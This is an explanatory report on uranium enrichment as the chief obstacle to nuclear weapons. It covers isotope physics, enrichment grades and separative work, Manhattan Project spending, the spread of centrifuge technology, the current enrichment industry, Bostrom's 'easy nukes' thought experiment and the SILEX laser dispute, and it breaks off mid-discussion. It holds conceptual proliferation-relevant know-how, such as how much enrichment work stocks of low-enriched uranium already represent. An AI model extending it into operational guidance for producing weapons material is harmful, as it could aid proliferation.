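# Uranium enrichment and the fissile-material barrier to nuclear weapons: could the spread of expertise overcome it?

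## Why does making a nuclear weapon depend on a scarce material?

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in a chain reaction that lasts a tiny fraction of a second. Very few materials can sustain such a reaction, and the two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. A state that wants a weapon must first make the material or get it from someone who has made it, and making it has always required large industrial plants.

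Ten states have made nuclear weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022): the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. The list is short even though the basic physics has been public since the 1940s. A common explanation is that other states lack the material, not the knowledge. The list alone doesn't prove this, because most states have never tried to make a weapon.

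### Two isotopes of one metal

Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons can differ. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Uranium-235 (U-235) has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 (U-238) has 146, according to the US Department of Energy's *Isotopes*. Natural uranium is about 99.3% U-238 and only 0.7% U-235.

Those three neutrons determine which isotope can sustain a chain reaction. A nucleus gains energy when it absorbs a neutron. In U-235 this gain is more than enough to split the nucleus, even if the neutron is very slow. The nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In U-238 the gain alone is too small to cause a split. The difference arises because neutrons bind more tightly in pairs. U-235 has an odd number of neutrons, 143, so an added neutron completes a pair and releases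 extra energy. This doesn't happen in U-238, which has an even number, 146.

A fast enough neutron can make up the shortfall with its kinetic energy and split U-238. But the neutrons released by fission soon lose speed in collisions, and below a certain energy U-238 absorbs them without splitting. Natural uranium has roughly 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, so a lump of it will not explode, however large it is.

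Physicists therefore call U-235 "fissile" and U-238 merely "fissionable". In arms control, "fissile material" means material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains a fissile isotope but is not fissile material in this sense.

The obvious remedy is to remove the U-238, but this is difficult. Chemists usually separate two substances by finding a chemical that reacts with only one of them. Chemical behaviour depends on an atom's electrons, and the number of electrons follows the number of protons, which is the same in both isotopes. The isotopes are therefore very similar chemically, though not identical, as textbooks often claim. Iraq even explored a chemical method of enrichment, but the differences are too small for ordinary chemistry to exploit. That leaves the difference in mass, which is about 1.3%. When American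 scientists first took up the problem during the Second World War, they correctly expected physical separation to be "extremely difficult and expensive", in the words of Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Uranium occurs in almost all soil, rock and water, and a state can mine it or buy it. In *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) examined why ten states that pursued nuclear weapons, some unsuccessfully, chose uranium, plutonium or both. The supply of uranium ore settled the choice in only one case. Fissile material is therefore scarce because of the processing needed to make it, not because uranium is rare.

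### Grades of enrichment

Enrichment means raising the share of U-235 above its natural level. The effort it takes has its own measure, separative work. The trade and the inspectors sort the product into grades:

| Grade | Share of U-235 | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 0.7% | feed for enrichment; fuel for some reactors |
| Low-enriched uranium (LEU) | above natural, below 20% | reactor fuel, typically 3.5–5% |
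| High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the upper part of LEU | 5–20% | fuel for some new reactor designs |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 20% or more | weapons, naval reactors, some research reactors |
| Weapons-grade uranium, the upper part of HEU | usually about 90% or more | weapons |

The 20% line is a convention, and the metal's properties do not change abruptly there. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from an American advocacy group, treats all HEU as potentially usable in weapons, given enough material and expertise. It also disputes the widespread belief that HALEU cannot be used in weapons, while granting that a weapon would need more of it. If that is right, the legal boundary between reactor fuel and weapon material is somewhat too high, which matters for reactor designs that need large amounts of HALEU.

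Anyone who holds HEU can easily dilute it with natural uranium to make reactor fuel, but reversing the dilution requires an enrichment plant.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, uses a unit called a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should worry inspectors. The IAEA (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The current values are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of U-235 contained in HEU. For uranium containing less than 20% U-235, the value is 75 kilograms of U-235, or 10 tonnes of uranium if it is natural.

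These are accounting figures that the IAEA uses to set a goal for its inspections. The agency wants to be able to conclude that no amount this large has gone unaccounted for at a facility over an accounting period. The figures allow for losses in processing, and they do not describe the contents of any weapon. The IAEA also warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

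### The plutonium route

A state can avoid enrichment by using plutonium instead, but it still needs heavy industry. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, but it forms in a nuclear reactor when U-238, the isotope that is useless for a bomb, captures a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Some types of reactor can do this with natural uranium as fuel, so this route does not require an enrichment plant.

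The plutonium comes out mixed into spent fuel, and the operator must extract it, a step called reprocessing. Reprocessing is easier than enrichment in one respect, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and ordinary chemical methods can separate them. But spent fuel is so radioactive that people cannot work near it unprotected, and a reprocessing plant needs heavy shielding and remote-controlled equipment.

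The plutonium route needs two large installations, one of them a reactor, while the uranium route needs only one. The reactor is the harder of the two to hide because it gives off heat, and satellites can detect its building, its cooling towers or the warm plume it discharges. Grape and colleagues point out that enrichment plants can be more compact and have fewer detectable emissions.

The ten states considered here all pursued uranium, plutonium or both, and none found a third route. The United States and the Soviet Union took both routes at once. South Africa took only the uranium route. Israel, India and Sweden began with plutonium. Sweden, which gave up its weapons plans in 1968, had never seriously considered enrichment because its planners thought it too demanding and too expensive. Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran all moved towards uranium after starting with plutonium or with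 both. Grape and colleagues trace most of these choices to foreign relations, meaning who would sell a reactor, share a design or leak one.

### What the first programme paid for

Detailed accounts show how the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent its money. The project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford, Washington State, and designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The figures below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, part of a historical audit of American nuclear spending. The last column gives the part of each site's spending that went on plant rather than operations, using a further breakdown from the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

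| Site | Spending to end of 1945 | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Everything else | $237 million | 13% | 52% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, about twenty-one dollars for every dollar spent at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Oak Ridge's total includes a research laboratory, a headquarters and utilities, but its three enrichment plants alone account for 53% of the project's cost. The largest, K-25, cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos.

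Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the total cost at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, some $300 million more than the Brookings table. Even if none of the extra money went to Oak Ridge or Hanford, those two sites would still account for over 70% of the total.

Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's money went into building a production system that could go on making material for years. Brookings's average of $5 billion per bomb, in 1996 dollars, is therefore misleading, because it divides the project's whole cost by the four bombs produced by August 1945. Wellerstein argues that the bomb was at least as much a project of industrial production as of science. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, made a similar point to Congress in 1945, saying that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists could not have built it on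 their own. Wellerstein also cites Germany, whose physicists were wrong on some points and behind on others, but not hopelessly far off. Germany never reached the stage of turning laboratory understanding into an industry.

The wartime bill is a poor guide to what a newcomer would pay. The Americans went first, in a hurry, and built several kinds of plant side by side because nobody knew which would work. A later programme that knows which kind works can skip the failures.

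The other, more serious caution is that money spent on a plant is partly spent on knowledge. Wellerstein notes that official accounts after the war included a good deal of physics, which scientists elsewhere largely knew already, but left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how behind the production plants. The Oak Ridge and Hanford rows of the table therefore include some of the cost of the Manhattan Project's expertise. The spending figures show that making the material cost far more than designing the weapon, but they cannot separate the cost of construction from the cost of learning how to make the plants work.

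### The claim, and three meanings of "barrier"

The view that fissile material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon has changed little in 25 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American research institute, called it "the major technical barrier" and judged that most states could design an early type of atomic bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls lack of material "the main constraining factor", and Grape and colleagues call producing it the most challenging part of the work. McClatchy News interviewed six specialists for *How difficult is building a nuclear weapon?* (2025), after American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. One of them, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, said that obtaining the material is "widely seen as the most difficult" step. Another, Sharon Squassoni, a professor of international affairs, said that nobody pretends the secrecy of weapon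 designs is an obstacle.

This agreement is some evidence, but less than the number of sources suggests, because most of them repeat a shared judgement without testing it afresh. These experts mean that knowledge of how a simple bomb works is easy to get. The Carnegie Endowment adds that a reliable weapon still takes a technical team with special facilities and money, and is hardly a job for one person in a home workshop. Building and running an enrichment plant also requires different knowledge, some of which is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and not from documents. The claim to test is therefore that a state or group with all the expertise others could pass on would still find the material the hardest thing to get.

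Whether that holds depends on what the barrier consists of, and writers use the word for at least three different things.

One reason is that the material is physically difficult to produce. The uranium isotopes differ in mass by only 1.3%, and spent fuel is dangerously radioactive. These obstacles are permanent and face every producer. Better methods can make separation cheaper, as gas centrifuges did when they displaced the methods of the 1940s, but they cannot change the difference in mass.

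Another difficulty is organisational. Somebody has to find the money, recruit and keep the staff, build the plant and sustain the effort until it produces results. Germany's wartime failure is an example of this difficulty. Nicholas Miller, another of the specialists McClatchy News consulted, says the states that succeeded took about ten years on average.

The last part of the barrier is the risk of being caught. Since the 1970s, supplier states have made enrichment and reprocessing technology steadily harder to buy. The IAEA says one purpose of its inspections is to deter states through early detection, though it concedes that nobody can really quantify the effect. Discovery can bring diplomatic pressure, sabotage or bombing, and Iran has faced all three. This part of the barrier is political and depends on other states' ability to notice a weapons effort and their willingness to act.

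The Manhattan Project faced no inspectors or export controls, so its costs reflect the physical and organisational difficulty of making fissile material, but not the risk of being caught.

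## How is uranium enriched, and why has it been hard?

Making HEU is physically hard mainly because a single separation step enriches the uranium so little. Most methods use a gas whose molecules contain other atoms besides uranium. These atoms add the same mass whichever isotope is present, so they reduce the 1.3% difference in mass between the isotopes to less than 1% between the molecules. At the same temperature, the lighter molecules move only about 0.4% faster. A method that relies on this speed difference, as the main Cold War method did, can at best raise the U-235 share from 0.711% to about 0.714% in one pass.

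Operators therefore repeat the separation many times, in a chain of stages called a cascade. Each stage sends its slightly enriched gas forward to the next stage and its slightly depleted gas back to an earlier one, so that little U-235 is wasted. In the older type of American plant, the gas had to pass through many hundreds of stages just to become reactor fuel, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The principle is simple, but it is hard to build the same equipment hundreds or thousands of times over and keep nearly all of it running together for years.

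The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) defines the SWU as a measure of the effort needed to separate uranium of a given U-235 content into a richer part and a poorer part, known as the tails. The work required depends on the amount of uranium, how far the U-235 content of the richer part must rise, and how thoroughly the plant removes U-235 from the tails. A plant short of uranium can do more work to leave less U-235 in the tails, while a plant with cheap uranium can do less work and leave more. Power companies usually supply their own uranium and pay the enricher for the separative work.

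Two plants can do the same amount of separative work while using very different amounts of electricity, and this difference eventually determined which method the industry kept.

### Counting atoms

A simple count shows where most of the effort goes. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms for each atom of U-235. Suppose that enrichment keeps the U-235 atom and takes away the U-238 atoms around it:

| U-235 share | Atoms in all per U-235 atom | U-238 atoms among them | Original U-238 removed |
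|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 139 | none |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 20 | 19 | 86% |
| 20% (the HEU line) | 5 | 4 | 97% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Measured by atoms removed, reactor fuel is closer to weapons material than to natural uranium, although the percentages in the first column make it look much closer to natural uranium. *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (Katz 2023), a graphic for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, shows nearly the same result starting from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium. Producing reactor fuel removes 860 atoms of U-238, enriching that fuel to 20% removes another 105, and reaching roughly weapons-grade removes only 27 more.

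Atom counts overstate how much of the work is done at low enrichment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, says in *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) that reaching 5% takes about 70% of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium, not the 86% that the atom count suggests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, puts the figure for 20% at about 90%, not 97%. The figures differ because U-238 atoms get harder to remove as they become scarcer and the plant has to process more material for each one, while the count treats them all as equally hard. On these figures, removing a U-238 atom above 20% enrichment takes roughly four times as much work as removing one below 5%. The exact percentages also depend on how much U-235 the operator leaves in the tails.

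Even with that correction, a country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel starts with most of the enrichment work already done. If the stock is HALEU close to the 20% line, about nine-tenths of the work is done. There is also less material left to process, since at 5% only one in seven of the original uranium atoms remains. *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives the small remaining step as the reason governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive and supervise them so tightly.

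To make HEU, however, a country that has bought reactor fuel but cannot enrich it would still have to build and run a cascade, although a smaller one than it would need to start from natural uranium. A stock of LEU is more worrying when its owner also has a working enrichment plant, because operators can reconfigure a commercial plant to produce HEU, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out.

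### Three plants for one bomb

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, put two enrichment methods into production at Oak Ridge, and the Army later added a third as a supplement and backup.

Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply, so the two isotopes land in slightly different places. The method separates the isotopes far more completely in one pass than the other methods do, but it handles very little uranium at a time. The physicist Ernest Lawrence developed it, and the plant built for it, Y-12, began operating in the autumn of 1943. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, the plant's design kept changing during construction, and unexpected equipment faults slowed its progress to full operation.

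Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier that lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily. The K-25 diffusion plant was the largest building in the world when it was built. Its planners expected it to produce most of the U-235, but the project had so much trouble making a suitable barrier that in the summer of 1943 it reduced K-25's role to supplying partly enriched uranium to Y-12.

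With both plants still in doubt well into 1944, the Army turned to liquid thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing. When a tall column of liquid is hotter on one side, the lighter isotope gathers near that side. Contractors built the plant, S-50, in 69 days. The government shut it in 1946. The National Park Service, which now runs the Manhattan Project's historical sites, judges that S-50 cost too much and used too much power for what it produced.

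The three plants eventually worked in sequence. S-50 raised the uranium to at most 0.9% U-235, K-25 raised it to 1.1%, then 7% and later 23% as more of the building came into use, and Y-12 raised it to 90%, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*. Although S-50 added only 0.2 percentage points, going from 0.7% to 0.9% removes about a fifth of the U-238. When K-25 was delivering uranium at 23%, less than 3% of the original U-238 remained in what it sent to Y-12. Together, the three plants produced enough for one uranium bomb by the end of the war.

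### Diffusion takes over

The United States gave up electromagnetic separation, the method used at Y-12, after the war because it was inefficient, expensive and used enormous amounts of electricity, according to NTI's *Nuclear 101*. Gaseous diffusion also used enormous amounts of electricity, but it ran continuously and could handle uranium in bulk, and it became the dominant method of the Cold War. The United States added large diffusion plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. In 1985 it still had 64% of the world's enrichment business, according to Nuclear News' *Panelists talk domestic enrichment expansion at Global 2026* (2026).

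A diffusion plant was hard to hide because it needed vast buildings and power lines that led straight to it. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes how CIA analysts discovered one from a photograph, printed in a Soviet magazine, of the inside of an electrical station near Sverdlovsk. Over several months, they matched the switchboard in the picture to known users of electricity, found a large amount of power they could not account for, and traced it to the plant.

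Diffusion's heavy use of electricity also ended its commercial use. It takes about fifty times as much electricity per unit of separative work as a modern centrifuge plant, on the World Nuclear Association's figures. The last big American plants, Portsmouth and Paducah, closed in 2001 and 2013, and the French plant at Tricastin closed in 2012, according to the WISE Uranium Project, an independent group that tracks the uranium industry.

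Newer technology has replaced nearly all diffusion plants worldwide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it has replaced all of them, but SIPRI still lists two, both tiny by commercial standards: one at Heping in China, which serves both military and civilian purposes, and one at Pilcaniyeu in Argentina. Argentina has announced the revival of its plant more than once, but SIPRI finds no evidence of production.

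### Two methods that stayed at the margin

Aerodynamic methods force a fast stream of gas along a curved path, so that the heavier molecules drift towards the outside of the bend. The effect is like that of a centrifuge, except that the equipment stands still. South Africa developed a version called Helikon and used the aerodynamic method to enrich the uranium for its weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*, such processes use a lot of electricity and cannot compete economically. South Africa eventually closed its plant. The Helikon plant had a capacity of 300,000 SWU a year, compared with 11.3 million for Paducah, according to a table published by the Parliament of Australia.

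South Africa's choice shows that an enrichment method can fail commercially and still produce the uranium for a bomb. A weapons programme needs far less separative work than a fuel business does, and its government may not care much about the price. Methods listed as "obsolete" are therefore those no company would build today, but a government could still return to one if it could pay for the power and accept the risk of detection.

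Chemical exchange relies on a very small difference in how the two isotopes react chemically. Two uranium compounds in contact swap atoms, and slightly more of one isotope ends up in one of the compounds. France developed a process of this kind to the pilot-plant stage but never used it for production, according to the World Nuclear Association.

### How the centrifuge was lost and found

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, the lighter ones stay nearer the centre, and the machine draws off the two streams separately. One pass achieves more than ten times as much enrichment as a pass through a diffusion barrier, so a plant needs far fewer stages. But each machine handles little gas, so operators have to run many side by side.

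The centrifuge now dominates the industry, and the Manhattan Project favoured it early on. In 1941 the project gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein, 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). All the work went to Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, the country's leading expert. His machine could separate the isotopes but could not run for long without breaking down. The Army withdrew its support in January 1944, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

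The solution came from the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist whom the Soviets had taken prisoner, worked with the physicist Max Steenbeck and others. By the mid-1950s they had a machine that ran reliably. The Soviets released Zippe in 1956. He then promoted the design in Europe and the United States, and in 1958 and 1959 he rebuilt it at Beams's university, in a project that the American government had not classified.

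Wellerstein draws this account from the research of R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear proliferation. Kemp concludes that the improvements that made the centrifuge work needed no special materials and relied on engineering ideas mostly from around 1900. He argues that the Manhattan Project could have had a working centrifuge during the war if Beams had developed the design further. If so, the project spent more than half its budget on other enrichment plants partly because one laboratory missed a few mechanical solutions.

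That judgement is made with hindsight, and the Soviet group had years to work, while Groves was trying to finish before the end of a war. An enrichment plant also needs many centrifuges connected together, and an American study of February 1960 found no sign that anyone had successfully run even two that way. Kemp's history does show that missing expertise can make a method look physically impossible when it isn't. It also shows how quickly such expertise can spread, since Zippe carried most of what mattered out of the Soviet Union in his head.

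### Why the change mattered politically

The American government began to block the spread of centrifuges before they were of much use. In 1954 Brazil sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about the technology, and asked permission to buy three small centrifuges from a German firm. These would have taken many years to produce enough HEU for a bomb. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) shows from declassified documents that the State Department nevertheless opposed the sale as "contrary to U.S. interests". The Western Allies still occupied West Germany, and the occupation authorities refused the sale.

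After Zippe's results, Union Carbide, which ran the laboratory at Oak Ridge, estimated in a February 1960 study how long different kinds of country would need to produce weapons uranium with centrifuges. Its estimates were about five years for an advanced industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for one with limited industry such as Brazil, and eight for a country with almost none, which would also need help from an advanced one. The company concluded that a small secret plant would not generally be "too difficult" to build, though the least industrial countries would struggle to hide one completely. It estimated that such a plant would need roughly a hundredth as much power as a diffusion plant, or even less.

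The forecast extrapolated from single machines to whole plants, assuming that the gap between them was ordinary engineering that a competent country would solve. Its time estimates therefore deserve less weight than its comparison of diffusion and centrifuges. A diffusion plant was so large that other governments could see the building or trace its electricity use, and few states could afford either the building or the power. A centrifuge plant could be small, draw no more power than many ordinary factories and grow in stages. Centrifuges therefore lowered both the physical barrier and the risk of being caught, although the underlying physics had not changed.

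Washington responded in 1960 and 1961 by reaching a "gentlemen's agreement" with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands that all four would classify their centrifuge work. Few of those involved expected it to last forever. British experts pointed out that enough information was already public for others to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still make HEU. John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the secret could be kept but thought it worth trying.

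The United States controlled centrifuge information very tightly at home. Burr reports that only 495 Americans held clearances for it in late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. Much of that gap must reflect the small size of the American centrifuge programme, but it also meant that very few Americans knew the technology. The agreement lasted about fifteen years before the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology from Europe. That technology later reached Iran and North Korea as well.

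By Kemp's count, at least twenty countries had built or acquired centrifuge technology by 2012. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. The count supports part of this claim, because it shows that the technology has spread well beyond the great powers, but it combines countries that developed a centrifuge with countries that bought or stole one. SIPRI's list of significant centrifuge plants for 2025 includes only thirteen countries, and some of those host foreign-owned plants. Some of the countries missing from the list gave up by choice, so the gap between the two counts does not show how many would have failed.

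### The industry in 2025 and 2026

The centrifuge also broke up a commercial near-monopoly. Until about 1970 enrichment belonged mainly to the United States and the Soviet Union. In March of that year the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, which set up a joint enrichment company, Urenco, as WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, recounts. Urenco is now the second-largest enricher in the world. Adding up SIPRI's figures for individual plants gives this picture for 2025:

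| Operator or country | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (Rosatom) | 29.0 | 44% |
| Urenco (plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the US) | 17.5 | 27% |
| China | 10.7–11.7 | 17% |
| France (Orano) | 7.5 | 11% |
| All others | about 0.3 | under 1% |

The capacity in the last row is commercially negligible, but that row includes the plants of Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and India. Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta has less than a hundredth of the capacity of the single French plant. A country can therefore have too little capacity to matter in the fuel market and still have enough to alarm its neighbours. The Iranian figures date from February 2025, before Israeli and American attacks left the state of the plants uncertain.

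For about a decade after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the world had too much enrichment capacity. Stopping and restarting centrifuges is expensive, so operators kept them spinning while demand fell. The spot price of a separative work unit dropped from $160 in 2010 to $60 in 2016. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then raised concerns about supply. The United States has since banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers that end on 1 January 2028. Power Magazine reported in June 2026 that Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, covers only about a third of American demand. Russia remains the largest single supplier and will stay important to European power companies for now, according to an analyst quoted by S&P Global the same month.

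Nuclear News puts the American share of world enrichment in 2024 at less than 1%. That figure must leave out the Eunice plant, which is in the United States and has more than 6% of world capacity but belongs to a European company. Ownership matters for military uses because foreign-owned technology comes with promises of peaceful use. The United States, the first country to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, stopped making HEU in 1992. To rebuild its own capability, it gave the company BWXT a contract in September 2025 for a pilot centrifuge plant, to produce LEU for making tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in weapons, and eventually HEU for naval reactors.

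Commercial companies are expanding too. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists these among the main projects:

- Orano is enlarging its French plant by a third, with new production from 2028, and has applied to build a plant of similar size at Oak Ridge.
- Urenco is adding capacity in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, and plans to produce HALEU in Britain from 2031.
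- Centrus, an American company, plans to expand its small HALEU operation in Ohio.
- Global Laser Enrichment wants to build a plant at Paducah that would use lasers, a method with no commercial plant so far.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports, based on satellite images, that China has finished another large centrifuge plant at Emeishan. General Matter, a newcomer from California, applied in September 2026 for a licence to enrich uranium at Paducah, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 1, 2026* (2026).

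These companies' expansions show roughly how quickly enrichment can grow when expertise is not the problem. Urenco, which has worked with centrifuges for over fifty years, confirmed one expansion at Eunice in July 2023 and had the first new cascade running in May 2025. Construction of a new facility at the same site began in August 2026, and Urenco expects it to start production in 2032 and reach full capacity in 2036. Licensing and the pace of customers' orders account for some of that time, and the facility will be much larger than a weapons programme would need. Even so, Urenco told the Nuclear News panel that it has to work out how to recruit and keep enough skilled staff.

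Other companies have fared worse. Centrus's predecessor planned a large plant in Ohio for 2012, at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion, using a design from a major government research programme. The project ran short of money in 2009 and never got past demonstration cascades, the last of which stopped in 2016. Japan Nuclear Fuel planned a capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year at Rokkasho and has installed less than a tenth of that. It reports producing no enriched uranium since 2019. Stricter safety rules and weak demand probably explain much of the Japanese delay, and Centrus's problems were as much financial as technical. Both companies had access to engineers and a working centrifuge.

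## Could new physics or new tools make enrichment easy?

Enrichment is hard because of uranium's physical properties. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had made nuclear weapons easy to build. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, a nuclear explosion needs no fissile material, and anyone can set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and a couple of panes of glass.

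The story starts from real events. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. He later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject, and with Albert Einstein's help he alerted President Roosevelt. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard tries the same things, but they fail. He can't persuade many physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it for themselves.

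Controlling the materials would also fail, because no society can do without metal, and a government that confiscated glass and batteries would never find them all. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities, and that governments would respond with constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. He calls this the optimistic version, and in the pessimistic one, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

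The argument is convincing on one point, that if a weapon needed only common materials and simple instructions, neither secrecy nor ordinary policing could contain it for long. "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom writes. The argument also shows that the other parts of the barrier depend largely on physics. Organising a weapons programme is difficult, and hiding one is risky, mainly because the programme needs a large plant and years of work. Without the plant, both problems would nearly disappear.

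But the story is not evidence that a shortcut exists, and Bostrom doesn't present it as evidence. He uses it to introduce a broader hypothesis, that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that Bostrom's paper appeared when many people in the technology world were saying that "easy nukes" were getting closer, a claim the paper itself does not make.

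The thought experiment also removes two obstacles, since the imaginary bomb needs neither rare material nor skill. Someone who believes expertise has always been the real barrier could therefore accept every step of the story.

Bostrom's milder case is more useful for judging real technology. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky, fairly weak bomb. He thinks this might not threaten civilisation, because most cities would probably escape, but it would make a well-funded terrorist group such as Al-Qaeda much more dangerous. Even this would be far easier than past programmes, since the states that succeeded took about ten years on average and employed far more than five people. A new enrichment method could matter even if it made bombs much harder to build than in this case, if it let a few more states make HEU or let them make it undetected.

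### Sorting isotopes with light

Laser enrichment is the best real test of whether new physics could make enrichment easy, because it separates isotopes by a different effect from the one that diffusion plants and centrifuges use. Atoms and molecules absorb light only at certain wavelengths, which differ very slightly between U-235 and U-238. A precisely tuned laser can therefore give energy to one isotope and leave the other almost unaffected. The energised isotope then behaves differently, which allows a plant to separate the two.

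In principle, this avoids relying on the tiny difference in speed or weight that forces other methods to repeat a step many times. But in the most developed process, each pass still raises the enrichment only modestly and has to be repeated, according to *SILEX*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The plant may need fewer stages than a centrifuge plant, though.

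Several governments pursued laser enrichment. By the mid-1980s the United States had installed more than 1,300 centrifuges at Oak Ridge and was running another 700 in Ohio, but in 1986 it shut the project down in favour of a laser process, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (1991), reported in *Uranium Enrichment* that independent experts expected the laser demonstration to succeed. The auditors were less sure about what would follow, because technical problems remained, the demonstration would not produce the cost figures needed to judge a full plant, and nobody would have shown by then that the process could fit into the existing fuel industry.

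Those doubts proved justified. The government passed the programme to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a company it had created to run its enrichment business. USEC stopped the work in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, according to the physicist James Acton in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quoted the head of the programme as saying that even if the company solved the remaining problems, lasers would bring "too low a rate of return on investment for the risk involved". USEC went back to centrifuges, which already worked when the United States dropped them for the promise of lasers, and later planned the Ohio plant that ran short of money in 2009. The country ended up without either technology on a commercial scale.

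USEC judged lasers on commercial grounds, so the American failure doesn't prove that they are useless for making HEU. South Africa's aerodynamic plant supplied a weapons programme even though it was hopeless as a business. Elsewhere, most of those who tried lasers gave up largely because they could produce only tiny batches, according to a magazine article reposted by the blog Law in Action. That problem would stop a weapons programme as well as a fuel company.

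### The dispute over SILEX

The laser process that survived, SILEX ("separation of isotopes by laser excitation"), came from a private Australian company, Silex Systems. An agreement between the Australian and US governments allowed the company to transfer it to the United States. USEC backed it for a time, then decided in 2003 that it was too expensive to commercialise. General Electric bought the rights in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied in 2009 for a licence to build a commercial plant at Wilmington, North Carolina.

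In November 2004, before the American application, Greenpeace accused the Australian government of condoning proliferation by supporting Silex. The application raised the procedural question of whether anyone had to examine the proliferation risk before the US government allowed the plant.

In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the professional body of American physicists, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, to require a proliferation assessment from every company that wanted to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The society argued that the NRC looked at the relevant issues in separate parts of an application and never put them together. Francis Slakey, the society's associate director of public affairs, counted 2,386 responses in favour of the petition and one against, from the nuclear industry's lobby, according to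 Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). SpaceWar's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks Of Laser Enrichment Require Fuller NRC Review* (2012) reports that nineteen non-proliferation experts also wrote to the NRC in September 2012 to ask for a formal assessment of the Wilmington plant.

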